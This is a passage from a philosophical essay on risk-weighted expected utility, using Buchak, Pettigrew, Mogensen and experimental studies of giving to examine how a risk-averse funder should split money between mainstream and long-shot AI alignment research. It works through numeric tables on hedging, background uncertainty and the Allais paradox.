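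Giving everything to A, everything to B, or half to each adds 3 units on average, so an expected utility funder is indifferent. A risk-averse funder with r(p) = p² values backing one charity at 2.5 and splitting at 2.625, because splitting makes extreme results less likely and the middle result more likely. Splitting guarantees 3 units if exactly one method is certain to work well, but gains nothing if the methods always work or fail together.

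Buchak gives three exceptions, in which a risk-averse donor may do better to back a single charity. One charity might insure against a danger that already exists. Other donors might already have backed the rival charity. Or the rest of the world might be so uncertain that the charity with the higher expected value stochastically dominates a split. This table adds numbers for the first two, again with r(p) = p²:

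| Background | All to A | Half to each | All to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | 2.5 | 2.625 | 2.5 |
| 3 units worse whenever A's method works well | 1.25 | 0.875 | 0.5 |
| Other donors have already given A $200 | 5 | 5.125 | 5.25 |

Expected utility is the same across each row. In the second row, A does the most good when the world is at its worst. In the third, a donor who gives everything to B evens out the total, which diversifies the combined giving of all donors.

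A difference-averse donor subtracts the background before applying r, so the first row always applies to them. Buchak suggests this may be why many people split even small donations.

### A field that has mostly made one bet

Hard-world research seems to qualify for both exceptions in the table, because it insures against the failure of mainstream methods and other funders mostly back those methods. Reliable figures don't seem to exist for how much alignment spending would still help if mainstream methods failed, but Christiano's description of current work suggests that the field is lopsided toward those methods.

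These two reasons largely overlap. If mainstream methods fail, the world is in danger because developers were relying on them. A funder who gives hard-world research extra weight for insuring against that failure, and then more for offsetting the field's reliance on mainstream methods, counts the same benefit twice.

Alignment also differs from Buchak's charities in that the benefits of separate successes may not add together. Two charities that work well do more good than one, but if one successful alignment method is enough to prevent a catastrophe, a second adds no further benefit.

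### Hedging or plain expected value?

Suppose existing mainstream work has a 0.7 chance of success, and any success means survival. A funder can add another mainstream project with a 10% chance of success or a long shot with a 3% chance. In four fifths of the cases where the new mainstream project succeeds, existing work succeeds too, so the project adds only 2 percentage points to the survival probability P. The long shot succeeds only in worlds where everything else fails, so it adds the full 3 points.

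| Project | Chance of success | P afterwards | Gain in expected utility | Gain in REU, r(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 10% | 0.72 | 2.00 | 2.84 |
| Long shot | 3% | 0.73 | 3.00 | 4.29 |

A funder who considers only the probability of survival would also choose the long shot, so the choice doesn't require risk aversion, though people might call it hedging.

The long shot wins because it succeeds only in worlds where existing work fails. These are 30% of worlds, and the long shot has a 10% chance of working in them, compared with about 7% for the mainstream project. If the long shot's 3% overall chance were independent of the other work, it would add only 0.9 percentage points and lose. A funder should therefore ask how likely each project is to work *given that the rest has failed*. This chance can be lower than the project's overall chance of success, even for an unconventional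 project, because whatever made the other methods fail may make this one fail too.

Buchak mentions other reasons for splitting money that don't involve risk aversion. Each extra dollar may raise the chance of success by less than the one before, for instance when two well-funded charities are looking for different cures for the same disease. Or one charity may make another more useful, as when one helps diagnose a disease and the other helps cure it. Alignment work is similar, since detecting a misaligned model doesn't fix it. Snowden (2019) argues that the most persuasive reasons of this kind apply to large grant-making institutions and not to typical individual donors. A small gift rarely uses up the best opportunities in a field.

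Risk aversion does matter if a second success has some value. Suppose the surviving world is 12.5 units better when both the existing work and the new mainstream project succeed, perhaps because its AI systems are more useful. The mainstream project's expected gain rises to 2 + 0.08 × 12.5 = 3, the same as the long shot's. But its REU gain is only 2.92, compared with 4.29 for the long shot. The long shot could add as little as 2.1 percentage points to the chance of survival and still match the mainstream project's REU gain. Choosing it then would be hedging in Buchak's sense, because the funder would accept a lower expected value in return for a smaller chance of the worst outcome.

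Ambiguity aversion can favour the long shot even with only two outcomes. Suppose one expert puts P at 0.9, another puts it at 0.3, and the funder won't average them. Buchak describes a rule for this case, α-maximin, which takes a weighted average of an option's lowest and highest expected utility. Suppose the lowest overall expected utility, which here is the pessimist's, gets three quarters of the weight. If a mainstream project adds 3 points according to the optimist and 1 according to the pessimist, its value is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 3 = 1.5. A long shot with those figures reversed is worth 2.5, because it helps most if the pessimist is right. However, the long shot's own chance of success is probably harder to estimate, and the same rule would penalise it for that.

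### Does risk aversion fade in a large world?

The remaining exception, a widely uncertain background, could make risk aversion almost irrelevant. In *Longtermism and social risk-taking*, Stefánsson considers a policy with an even chance of losing 1 unit of wellbeing or gaining 2. A planner who squares probabilities and looks at the policy alone values it at −0.25 and rejects it. Stefánsson then adds the policy to an uncertain future with total wellbeing between −5 and 205 and an average of 100. Accepting it now raises the REU from 62.03 to 62.27, because the loss is no longer always the worst outcome and might come in a future that is otherwise very good, where it matters less.

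Bundling has a similar effect. Three independent copies of the policy are together worth 0.09, so the planner accepts all three. Zhao argues in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* that all but the most risk-averse people would prefer a long series of moral decisions to follow expected value. But if Stefánsson's three policies always succeed or fail together, the bundle is worth −0.75. Christiano thinks alignment methods that do the same job tend to fail together, so a large bundle of mainstream projects may be less safe than it looks.

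*Risk writ large* (Thoma and Weisberg, 2017) uses background uncertainty to challenge REU itself, taking as its example the Allais paradox, one of the main arguments for the theory. Most people prefer a sure $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. If those three amounts have utilities of 1, 2 and 0, a person who squares probabilities values the sure million at 1 and the gamble at 0.990, and so has the same preference.

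But REU is supposed to rank final outcomes, and having a million dollars isn't one, because a millionaire can still fall ill or lose a lawsuit. Thoma and Weisberg therefore replace each amount with a bell curve of possible lives, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The sure million is then worth about 0.887 and the gamble about 0.900, so the cautious person takes the gamble. They found that REU recovers the usual preferences only with an implausibly small spread, and often only with a very particular risk function.

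Buchak (2017), in *Replies to Commentators*, answers that the shape of the background uncertainty matters too. A million dollars makes the worst lives much less likely, and shifting a bell curve to the right doesn't capture that. With lopsided curves, and with $5 million worth only 1.3 times as much as $1 million, she recovers the usual preferences for a spread of up to 0.17. She admits these assumptions are speculative. She adds that people in the thought experiment are supposed to treat the million as a sure good. That is a fair defence of the Allais example, but it doesn't help a funder whose real choices all have uncertain backgrounds.

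The effect extends beyond REU. *Background Risk and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion* (Mu, Pomatto and colleagues, 2020) proves that, with enough independent background risk, accepting a favourable gamble stochastically dominates refusing it. Anyone whose rule respects stochastic dominance must then accept, however cautious they are. For an even chance of losing $10 or winning $11, a standard deviation of $200 in the person's other wealth is enough, provided that large losses are not too rare. People who still refuse either violate stochastic dominance or judge the gamble in isolation.

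Tarsney shows that the constraint is weaker for long shots. Suppose an option has a 50% chance of causing one death and a smaller chance of saving two lives. It has a higher expected value than doing nothing if the chance of saving two is above 25%. If the background is fairly modest, with a 95% chance of falling within a range of 1,000 lives, the option dominates doing nothing once that chance is above 25.2%. If success would save 2,000 lives instead, expected value requires a chance of only 0.025%, but dominance requires about 0.3%, twelve times as much.

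Greater uncertainty about the background lowers the required probability further. Tarsney argues that nobody knows the total value of the universe to within a billion lives, partly because nobody knows how many galaxies it contains. With that much uncertainty, a project with astronomical stakes could dominate saving one life for certain even if its chance of success were only around one in a billion. Christiano estimated that the Alignment Research Center would cut takeover risk by 0.4 percentage points, which is far above this threshold. If the theorem applied to such research, a funder who respected dominance could not reject it in favour of saving one life merely because its chance of success was small.

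### When the payoff depends on the background

These results require the background to be independent of what the project adds. A small independent benefit is as likely to arrive in a good future as in a bad one, so some of it gets more than its ordinary weight and some gets less. Risk aversion fades because these weights average exactly 1 for any risk function.

Hard-world research pays off when other things have gone badly, so it isn't independent in this way. With r(p) = p², a small benefit that arrives only in the worst fifth of futures gets an average weight of 1.8, and one that arrives only in the best fifth gets 0.2, however wide the range of possible futures is. So if hard worlds are among the worst futures, widening that range doesn't remove the extra weight on helping in them.

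Stefánsson excludes gambles that risk a catastrophe from his argument. He adds that a longer view can make a planner more averse to extinction. Suppose a gamble offers an even chance of gaining 2 units or losing every later opportunity. A planner who looks only two opportunities ahead might accept it, while one who looks a hundred ahead would refuse because they have much more to lose.

But the result depends on what the funder counts as the world. Someone who cares about value everywhere could treat humanity's survival as one uncertain part of a much larger total. A hard world in a universe full of flourishing life elsewhere might then rank above an easy world in a nearly empty universe. The next table assumes that survival is worth 100 units more than catastrophe, and that everything else is equally likely to be worth any amount within a given range, whatever happens with AI. The last two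 columns give the REU gain from a small increase in P as a multiple of the gain in expected value, with r(p) = p².

| Range of the independent background | P = 0.9 | P = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.80 | 0.20 |
| 100 units | 1.53 | 0.47 |
| 1,000 units | 1.08 | 0.92 |
| 10,000 units | 1.01 | 0.99 |

A wide independent background removes both the optimist's bonus for preventing catastrophe and the pessimist's penalty. If the background has a range of 10,000 units, both funders can count percentage points of survival.

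A funder who cares only about humanity's future can't rely on Tarsney's argument. There may be enormous uncertainty about how good that future would be, but most of that uncertainty applies only if we survive, so it spreads out the outcomes at the top of the ranking and leaves catastrophe at the bottom. For this funder, the multiples probably stay much closer to those in the first row. The argument is therefore strongest for people who care about the total value of the universe, and they need to be confident that the value of the rest of the universe varies independently of what happens here.

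### One grant or the whole field's budget

Buchak also asks whether charitable giving is an individual or a collective enterprise. If it is individual, a funder asks what "I" should do and treats everyone else's grants as part of the background. If it is collective, funders ask what "we" should do with all the money, and the background includes only what would happen if none of them gave.

Suppose mainstream methods can work in 75% of worlds, and each unit of mainstream funding removes a fifth of the remaining risk there. In the other 25%, only long shots can help, and each unit spent on them removes a twentieth of the remaining risk. The field has 20 units to spend:

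| Mainstream units | Long-shot units | P |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 0.741 |
| 13 | 7 | 0.784 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.770 |
| 0 | 20 | 0.160 |

The best split in whole units is 13 and 7. All the funders should agree on this split, however risk-averse they are, because only the probability of survival matters here. The field diversifies because the approaches work in different worlds and each has diminishing returns.

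A single funder shouldn't copy that split in their own grants. If the field had already spent 19 units on mainstream work and 1 on long shots, the next unit would raise the chance of survival by about 1.2 percentage points if it went to long shots and 0.2 if it went to mainstream work. The funder should then give everything to long shots until the two gains are about equal. If the field had already reached 13 and 7, the next unit would add 0.9 or 0.8 points depending on where it went, so the choice would hardly matter.

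The collective view also affects which long shots to fund. Suppose a field backs 20 projects, each with a 5% chance of success, and one success is enough. If the projects are independent, the chance that at least one works is 64%. If they all depend on the same assumption and succeed or fail together, that chance is only 5%. The expected number of successes is one in both cases. A funder choosing a single project might not notice this difference, but whoever plans the whole budget should fund different ideas rather than 20 versions of the most promising one.

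When outcomes have more than two values, risk aversion affects the best split, so Buchak's collective view needs a shared attitude to risk. She suggests that the group could combine its members' attitudes, adopt those of the people it wants to help, or use an objective standard. Without agreement, funders who differ in caution can each choose sensibly and still suffer the collective defeat that Greaves and colleagues describe. Even funders with identical attitudes need to talk to one another, because if they all notice the same neglected approach at once, together they may give it more than any of them thinks it should get.

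## Should a funder be risk-averse about outcomes at all?

Funders who look for a shared attitude to risk, as Buchak's collective view requires, assume that it can be reasonable not to be risk-neutral. Defenders of expected utility, however, think it is a mistake to give a bad outcome more weight than its probability, whether in a lottery or a research grant. Much of the argument goes back to the Allais paradox, which the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953.

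### The Allais choices

Somebody draws one of 100 numbered tickets, and the prize depends on the number. Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others’ risk attitudes and the long-run future*, sets out the four gambles like this:

| | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble A | $1 million | $5 million | $0 |
| Gamble B | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Gamble C | $0 | $5 million | $0 |
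| Gamble D | $0 | $1 million | $1 million |

People tend to choose B over A but C over D. No set of utilities makes both choices fit expected utility theory. B differs from A only in replacing a 10% chance of $5 million with an 11% chance of $1 million, and D differs from C in the same way, so under the theory someone who prefers B to A should also prefer D to C.

Risk-weighted expected utility (REU) allows someone to choose both B over A and C over D. If the prizes are worth 0, 100 and 200 units, someone who squares probabilities values B at 100 and A at 99.01, and C at 2.00 and D at 1.21. Squaring gives the step from 99% to 100% far more weight than the step from 10% to 11%.

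The choices violate the sure-thing principle, under which a person comparing two options should ignore any event in which both have the same result. A and B pay the same on tickets 1–89, as do C and D, and the two pairs are identical on the remaining tickets.

A funder can face the same choice. Suppose mainstream methods work in 89% of worlds, making each of those worlds worth 100 units. In the other 11%, a cautious project would secure a future also worth 100. An ambitious project would have a ten-in-eleven chance of securing a future worth 200 and a one-in-eleven chance of leading to a catastrophe, worth 0. A funder who squares probabilities picks the cautious project, as in A and B. But if the 89% of worlds were all catastrophes, the same funder would pick the ambitious one. Defenders of the principle find it absurd that the choice depends on worlds neither project can affect.

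### Buchak's case

In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak argues that this dependence can be rational, though she doesn't claim that people must be cautious. In her view, a person's preferences combine three attitudes: how much they value each outcome, how likely they think it is, and how much they care about what happens in the worse cases compared with the better ones. Expected utility theory allows people to differ in the first two but fixes the third. Buchak thinks the standard arguments for fixing it are too weak.

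In an example from Pettigrew, a birdwatcher named Sheila gets the same pleasure from every new species she sees. At one nature reserve she is sure to see 49 new species, and at another she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. Under expected utility theory, she should go to the second, but choosing the first hardly seems irrational. An exponent of only 1.03 is enough for a risk-weighted rule to favor the first.

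Some defenders of expected utility accommodate choices like these by redescribing the outcomes. Winning nothing after turning down a sure million may be worse than simply winning nothing, because of the regret. Buchak objects that such redescriptions tend either to fit almost any behaviour or to give inconsistent values. Pettigrew proposed one that avoids both problems by letting an outcome's value vary from gamble to gamble. Buchak tests it on a gamble between outcomes worth 3, 5 and 6, with probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. If the person squares probabilities, Pettigrew's method gives the outcomes new values of 5.1, 5.5 and 2.4, so the best outcome gets the lowest value. Subtracting 3 from each original utility should make no difference, but the new values become 0, 2.2 and 1.2, so the worst outcome gets the lowest value instead. It is hard to see what these numbers measure, and Buchak's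 separate risk function seems clearer.

Pettigrew also argued that risk-weighted values are poor estimates. Suppose the options are a bet that pays 100 on heads, a bet that pays 100 on tails, and a sure 50. Under expected utility theory, all three are worth 50, while a cautious person who squares the probability of winning values each bet at 25. However the coin lands, one bet pays 100 and the other pays nothing, so the squared errors add up to 5,000 for expected utility and 6,250 for the cautious person's values. Buchak points out that the cautious person still never chooses an option that is worse however the coin lands. The argument also treats the 25 as a forecast, but someone who would swap a bet for a sure 25 isn't predicting that the bet will pay 25.

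### Choices over time

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* describes inconsistency over time as the most widely discussed worry about theories that reject the sure-thing principle. It also lists a related worry, that people who follow these theories will turn down free information.

Both problems arise in the funder's choice between the cautious and the ambitious project. Suppose a free study would reveal whether mainstream methods work before the funder has to choose. If it showed that they fail, the ambitious project would be worth 200 × (10/11)², or about 165, and the cautious one only 100, so the funder would switch to the ambitious project. But today the funder values a plan that includes this switch at 99.01, less than the 100 from choosing the cautious project without the study, and so would prefer to choose without it.

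The funder might even give up some value to avoid learning the study's result. If they gave up half a unit to lock in the cautious project, every possible future would be worth 99.5, but they could have had 100 in every future by accepting the study and sticking to the cautious project whatever it found. An expected utility funder never faces this problem, because they prefer the ambitious project before the study and still prefer it if mainstream methods fail.

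Buchak has defended two ways of handling such cases. A sophisticated chooser predicts what they will do later and picks the best plan they will actually follow. A resolute chooser picks the best plan and sticks to it. The philosopher Rachael Briggs objects that sophisticated choice can't rescue REU. Buchak maintains that her theory survives the objection but concedes it has drawbacks.

Resolute choice looks better for a funder of alignment research, because such research partly provides information about how hard the problem is, and a funder shouldn't avoid that information. But a resolute funder may have to keep paying for a project after learning something that makes them prefer another, and it's fair to ask why they should. As in the earlier discussion of two-stage lotteries, this difficulty disappears if catastrophe and survival are the only outcomes.

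Briggs also points out a practical drawback. A funder who follows REU can't work out what a project would be worth if mainstream methods failed and then use that number in a larger calculation. Buchak replies that there are other natural ways to simplify a decision.

### Does an altruist have any reason for caution?

Snowden (2019), in *Should we give to more than one charity?*, argues that people choosing between gambles with other people's welfare should reject risk aversion and maximise expected welfare, even if they are allowed to be cautious about their own lives.

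An example shows the appeal of this view. Suppose 100 people have a fatal disease. One treatment is certain to save 49 of them, picked at random. Another has an even chance of saving everyone or no one. A funder who squares probabilities values the first at 49 lives and the second at 25, and so chooses the first. But each patient has a 49% chance of surviving with the first and a 50% chance with the second. All 100 should prefer the second, however cautious they are, because each has only their own life at stake.

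A defender could reply that losing all 100 people is more than a hundred times as bad as losing one, perhaps because a whole community would disappear. That may well be true, and something similar may be true of human extinction. But this is a claim about how bad the outcome is, so it belongs in the utilities, and an expected utility funder can accept it too.

In a 2015 paper on risk aversion and altruistic giving, Snowden concedes that short-term risk aversion may help donors stay motivated, since someone who backs only long shots might give up after years of failure. This is a sensible reason to include a few reliable projects, but it concerns the donor's morale and doesn't justify giving extra weight to bad futures.

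### Choosing for people whose attitudes are unknown

Buchak thinks that choosing for others calls for more caution. Under her Risk Principle, when we decide for another person, we should use that person's attitude to risk if we know it. Otherwise, we should use the most risk-avoidant attitude "within reason", so that they can't reasonably complain that we took too big a risk for them. Since nobody knows future people's attitudes to risk, she concludes that decisions that mainly affect them should be very cautious, and she applies this to climate policy.

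Some rational attitudes to risk are not "within reason". According to Mogensen, Buchak suggests that caring five times as much about the worse half of outcomes as about the better half is close to the limit. This means r(0.5) is 1/6, which gives an exponent of about 2.6 for risk functions of the form r(p) = pᵏ. Squaring, which gives the worse half three times as much weight, is within the limit, but the exponents of 10 and 50 in earlier examples are far outside it. If the survival probability P is 0.9, a small reduction in the chance of catastrophe is worth about 2.2 times its expected value at the limit, compared with 1.8 times under squaring.

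Pettigrew supports part of this with a mountaineering example. Eight roped climbers reach a dangerous stretch below the summit, and the leader can't consult the others before deciding whether to go on. If she falls, they will all be badly hurt. She knows they agree about the odds and about how good or bad each result would be. But three of them are risk-averse enough to want to turn back, while the other five want to continue. Pettigrew thinks she should turn back.

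He amends the principle so that the most cautious person doesn't always get their way. Evidence about people's attitudes should count even if it falls short of knowledge. If there is only a one-in-a-million chance that someone would refuse a risk, we may take it for them. In a group, cautious members should get extra weight but no veto, since otherwise a government could never build a nuclear power station. And the principle should apply only when somebody might be harmed. For example, a traveller doesn't wrong a cautious companion by picking Bucharest, which may be either good or wonderful, over Budapest, which is sure to be very good.

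Pettigrew suggests averaging the group's risk functions, giving the cautious members more weight. Suppose reaching the summit is worth 100, turning back 60 and serious injury 0, and the chance of success is 70%. Suppose also that the three cautious climbers square the probability of success, so they value continuing at 49. The other five are risk-neutral and value it at 70. A simple average is about 62, so the group continues. If each cautious climber counts double, the average falls to about 59 and they turn back.

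### People who may never exist

Mogensen argues that this method doesn't respect people's attitudes even when everyone already exists. Suppose Afryea and Beom-seok both have the usual Allais preferences. Option E gives Afryea gamble A and Beom-seok gamble D, while option F gives Afryea gamble B and Beom-seok gamble C.

| | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option E: Afryea / Beom-seok | $1m / $0 | $5m / $1m | $0 / $1m |
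| Option F: Afryea / Beom-seok | $1m / $0 | $1m / $5m | $1m / $0 |

Both people prefer F. But whichever ticket comes up, the two options give the same amounts, sometimes with the recipients swapped, so a funder who applies a risk function to total welfare must be indifferent between them. To respect the two people's attitudes, the funder would have to work out how much each option is worth to each person and then add up the results. Mogensen notes that someone who cares only about how good the outcome is can't consistently prefer F, so the funder would need a different kind of moral reason to prefer it.

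Pettigrew replies that maximising total welfare often overrides unanimous preferences. In his example, Ann is risk-neutral and Bob is slightly risk-averse. Both prefer that Ann take a gamble on a coin toss, but total welfare is one unit higher, whichever way the coin lands, if Bob takes it, so any plausible rule for maximising the total will choose Bob. Pettigrew adds that only the choice of risk function needs to be justified to the people affected, because ethics and evidence settle the values and probabilities. Mogensen answers that if the aim is to respect people's attitudes, it makes little sense to choose E when both people affected want F. Their shared risk function can't justify choosing E, because E and F would tie under any risk function.

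Adding up what each option is worth to each person has a worse problem when the choice affects who will exist. To work out what a gamble is worth to Beom-seok, the funder needs to know how well off he is in every outcome, and he has no level of welfare in an outcome where he never exists. Some philosophers set his welfare in that outcome at zero. Mogensen finds this unbelievable, and compares it to giving logic a temperature.

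The funder could instead value each possible population separately, assuming it exists, and then apply the risk function across populations. Mogensen shows how this goes wrong, with an example he credits to Timothy Luke Williamson. The example has three equally likely states, and a dash means the person doesn't exist in that state.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afryea | 4 | 10 | 0 |
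| Beom-seok | – | 0 | 10 |
| Csaba, gamble G | 0 | 0 | – |
| Csaba, gamble H | 0 | 0 | 1 |

H differs from G only by adding a life worth living in the third state. Yet if everyone's risk function squares probabilities, G is worth 6.67 and H is worth 4.56. Under H, the second and third states contain the same three people, so the method treats those states as one population and applies the risk function within it as well as across populations. A funder who ranks worlds instead of outcomes can make the same mistake.

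Mogensen concludes that no known method both respects people's attitudes to risk when the population is fixed and gives acceptable results when it isn't. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh objected that our choices change which attitudes future people will have. Mogensen's objection is more fundamental, because it would still apply if everyone who might ever live had the same attitude.

### What is left for a funder of alignment research

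The argument from respect still works for people who are already alive. If a catastrophe would kill all of them, they share one fate, so the two ways of adding up give the same result. If everyone squares probabilities and P is 0.9, a funder who respects their attitudes should prefer research that raises the chance of survival over a sure benefit with the same expected value for each person. If P is 0.1, respecting their attitudes would count against the research.

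A funder can't claim to be cautious on behalf of people who will exist only if humanity survives, and those people account for most of the value in many arguments for preventing extinction. The funder can still appeal to its own attitude to how the world turns out, and Mogensen's objection doesn't apply to that. Buchak's view allows one funder to give bad futures extra weight and another with the same evidence to decline, while Snowden's implies that neither should give them extra weight. Snowden's view seems to me more convincing for a funder whose only aim is to help others, because the example of the 100 patients is hard to answer. But the question is far from settled, and risk aversion about outcomes is easier to defend than aversion to making no difference, which can lead a funder to choose worse prospects for the world.

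### How people weigh small chances

Pettigrew cites evidence that most people are risk-averse, but experiments suggest a more complicated pattern. A funder who wants to use people's actual attitudes would have to account for that pattern.

Exley (2016), in *Excusing Selfishness in Charitable Giving*, asked 100 Stanford students to value lotteries that paid either them or the American Red Cross. First she found out how much the charity had to receive for each student to value it as highly as $10 for themselves. The average was $17.30 among the 57 students in her main analysis. (Most of the others wouldn't give up $10 even if the charity received $30.) The students then valued lotteries that offered these prizes with chances from 5% to 95%. Averaged over all the kinds of lottery she used, her results give these values, as a percentage of the value of the same prize for certain:

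| Chance of winning | 5% | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average value | 15% | 21% | 33% | 51% | 69% | 81% | 85% |

People overvalued small chances of winning and undervalued large ones, which is the standard inverse-S pattern. If a prize's value is proportional to its size, as Exley assumes, these percentages can serve as a rough risk function. That function is steep near 0 and 1 and fairly flat in between, whereas r(p) = p² gets steadily steeper.

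The next table uses straight lines between the measured points to value one percentage point of survival, with catastrophe worth 0 and survival 100.

| Change in P | Gain in expected utility | Gain with r(p) = p² | Gain with the measured weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 to 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.95 | 3.0 |
| 0.80 to 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.61 | 0.8 |
| 0.50 to 0.51 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 0.7 |
| 0.20 to 0.21 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.8 |
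| 0.02 to 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 2.9 |

With the measured weights, research gets a bonus when catastrophe is either very unlikely or almost certain. An extreme pessimist would value the research highly because it offers a small chance of escape. People with less extreme views, including those who put the risk of catastrophe at 20%, would discount it.

The same weights change the order of Buchak's three programmes. If her very bad and very good outcomes each had a probability of 3%, the existential insurance and the lottery ticket would each gain about 3 units and the steady increase only about 0.9, whereas a squared risk function would put the lottery ticket last. These figures come from students choosing between small sums, so they are a poor guide to how anyone would weigh the end of humanity. Still, they show that "most people are risk-averse" isn't enough to justify using a convex risk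 function on everyone's behalf.

### Risk as an excuse

Exley mainly wanted to know whether people use risk as an excuse not to give. When the students compared a charity lottery with a sure amount for the charity, or a lottery for themselves with a sure amount for themselves, they treated the two kinds of risk almost identically. But when they had to choose between money for themselves and money for the charity, a 5% chance that the charity would get nothing cut the value they put on its lottery by 32%, compared with 8% when only the charity's money was at stake.

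Meanwhile, participants became more tolerant of risk in their own lotteries. A 50% chance of getting nothing reduced the value of those lotteries by only about 40%, compared with about 50% when the charity had nothing to lose from the choice. A general dislike of risk can't explain both changes. Exley found a similar pattern in another study, where the money went to another participant instead of a charity. So donors who turn down a long shot because it is risky may sometimes really want to keep the money. A foundation that has already set its money aside for grants has less reason to use risk as an excuse.

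Cettolin, Riedl and Tran (2016), in *Giving in the Face of Risk*, also found that people tend to give less when the recipients face more risk. In their experiments, a giver's attitude to risk helped predict how much they gave.

*Sure-thing vs. probabilistic charitable giving* (Schoenegger and Costa-Gomes, 2022) tested whether such attitudes explain choices between real charities. The study recruited 1,506 people, representative of the UK population, and analysed the answers of 1,245. Participants earned 75 pence and could give some of it to one of two charities. One, the "sure-thing" charity, provided deworming, cash transfers or malaria nets. The other worked on preventing pandemics, nuclear war or, in the case of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, AI catastrophe.

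Only 35.8% gave anything, and 84.7% of those who did chose the sure-thing charity. Later, each participant saw a single charity picked at random. Of those who saw a sure-thing charity, 36.3% gave, compared with 22.8% of those who saw one of the others.

To measure attitudes to risk, the experimenters asked participants how many of 25 boxes to open. Of these, 24 were worth 2 pence each, and the other contained a bomb that wiped out the winnings. Someone who squares probabilities would open eight. The experimenters counted anyone who opened fewer than 13 as risk-averse, although opening 12 wins as much on average as opening 13. By this measure, 83.7% of participants were risk-averse. But the more risk-averse participants were no more likely to choose the sure-thing charity, and dislike of unknown probabilities didn't predict the choice either. Beliefs about impact were much more closely related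 to the choice, and people who gave to a long-shot charity tended to think it had more impact.

This counts against the view that malaria nets are popular because donors are risk-averse. All three long-shot charities try to prevent very bad outcomes, so donors who were risk-averse about outcomes should, if anything, have favoured them. The stakes were only pennies, and a game about boxes may not measure how people feel about catastrophes. Still, the simplest explanation is that most donors doubted that these charities would achieve much.
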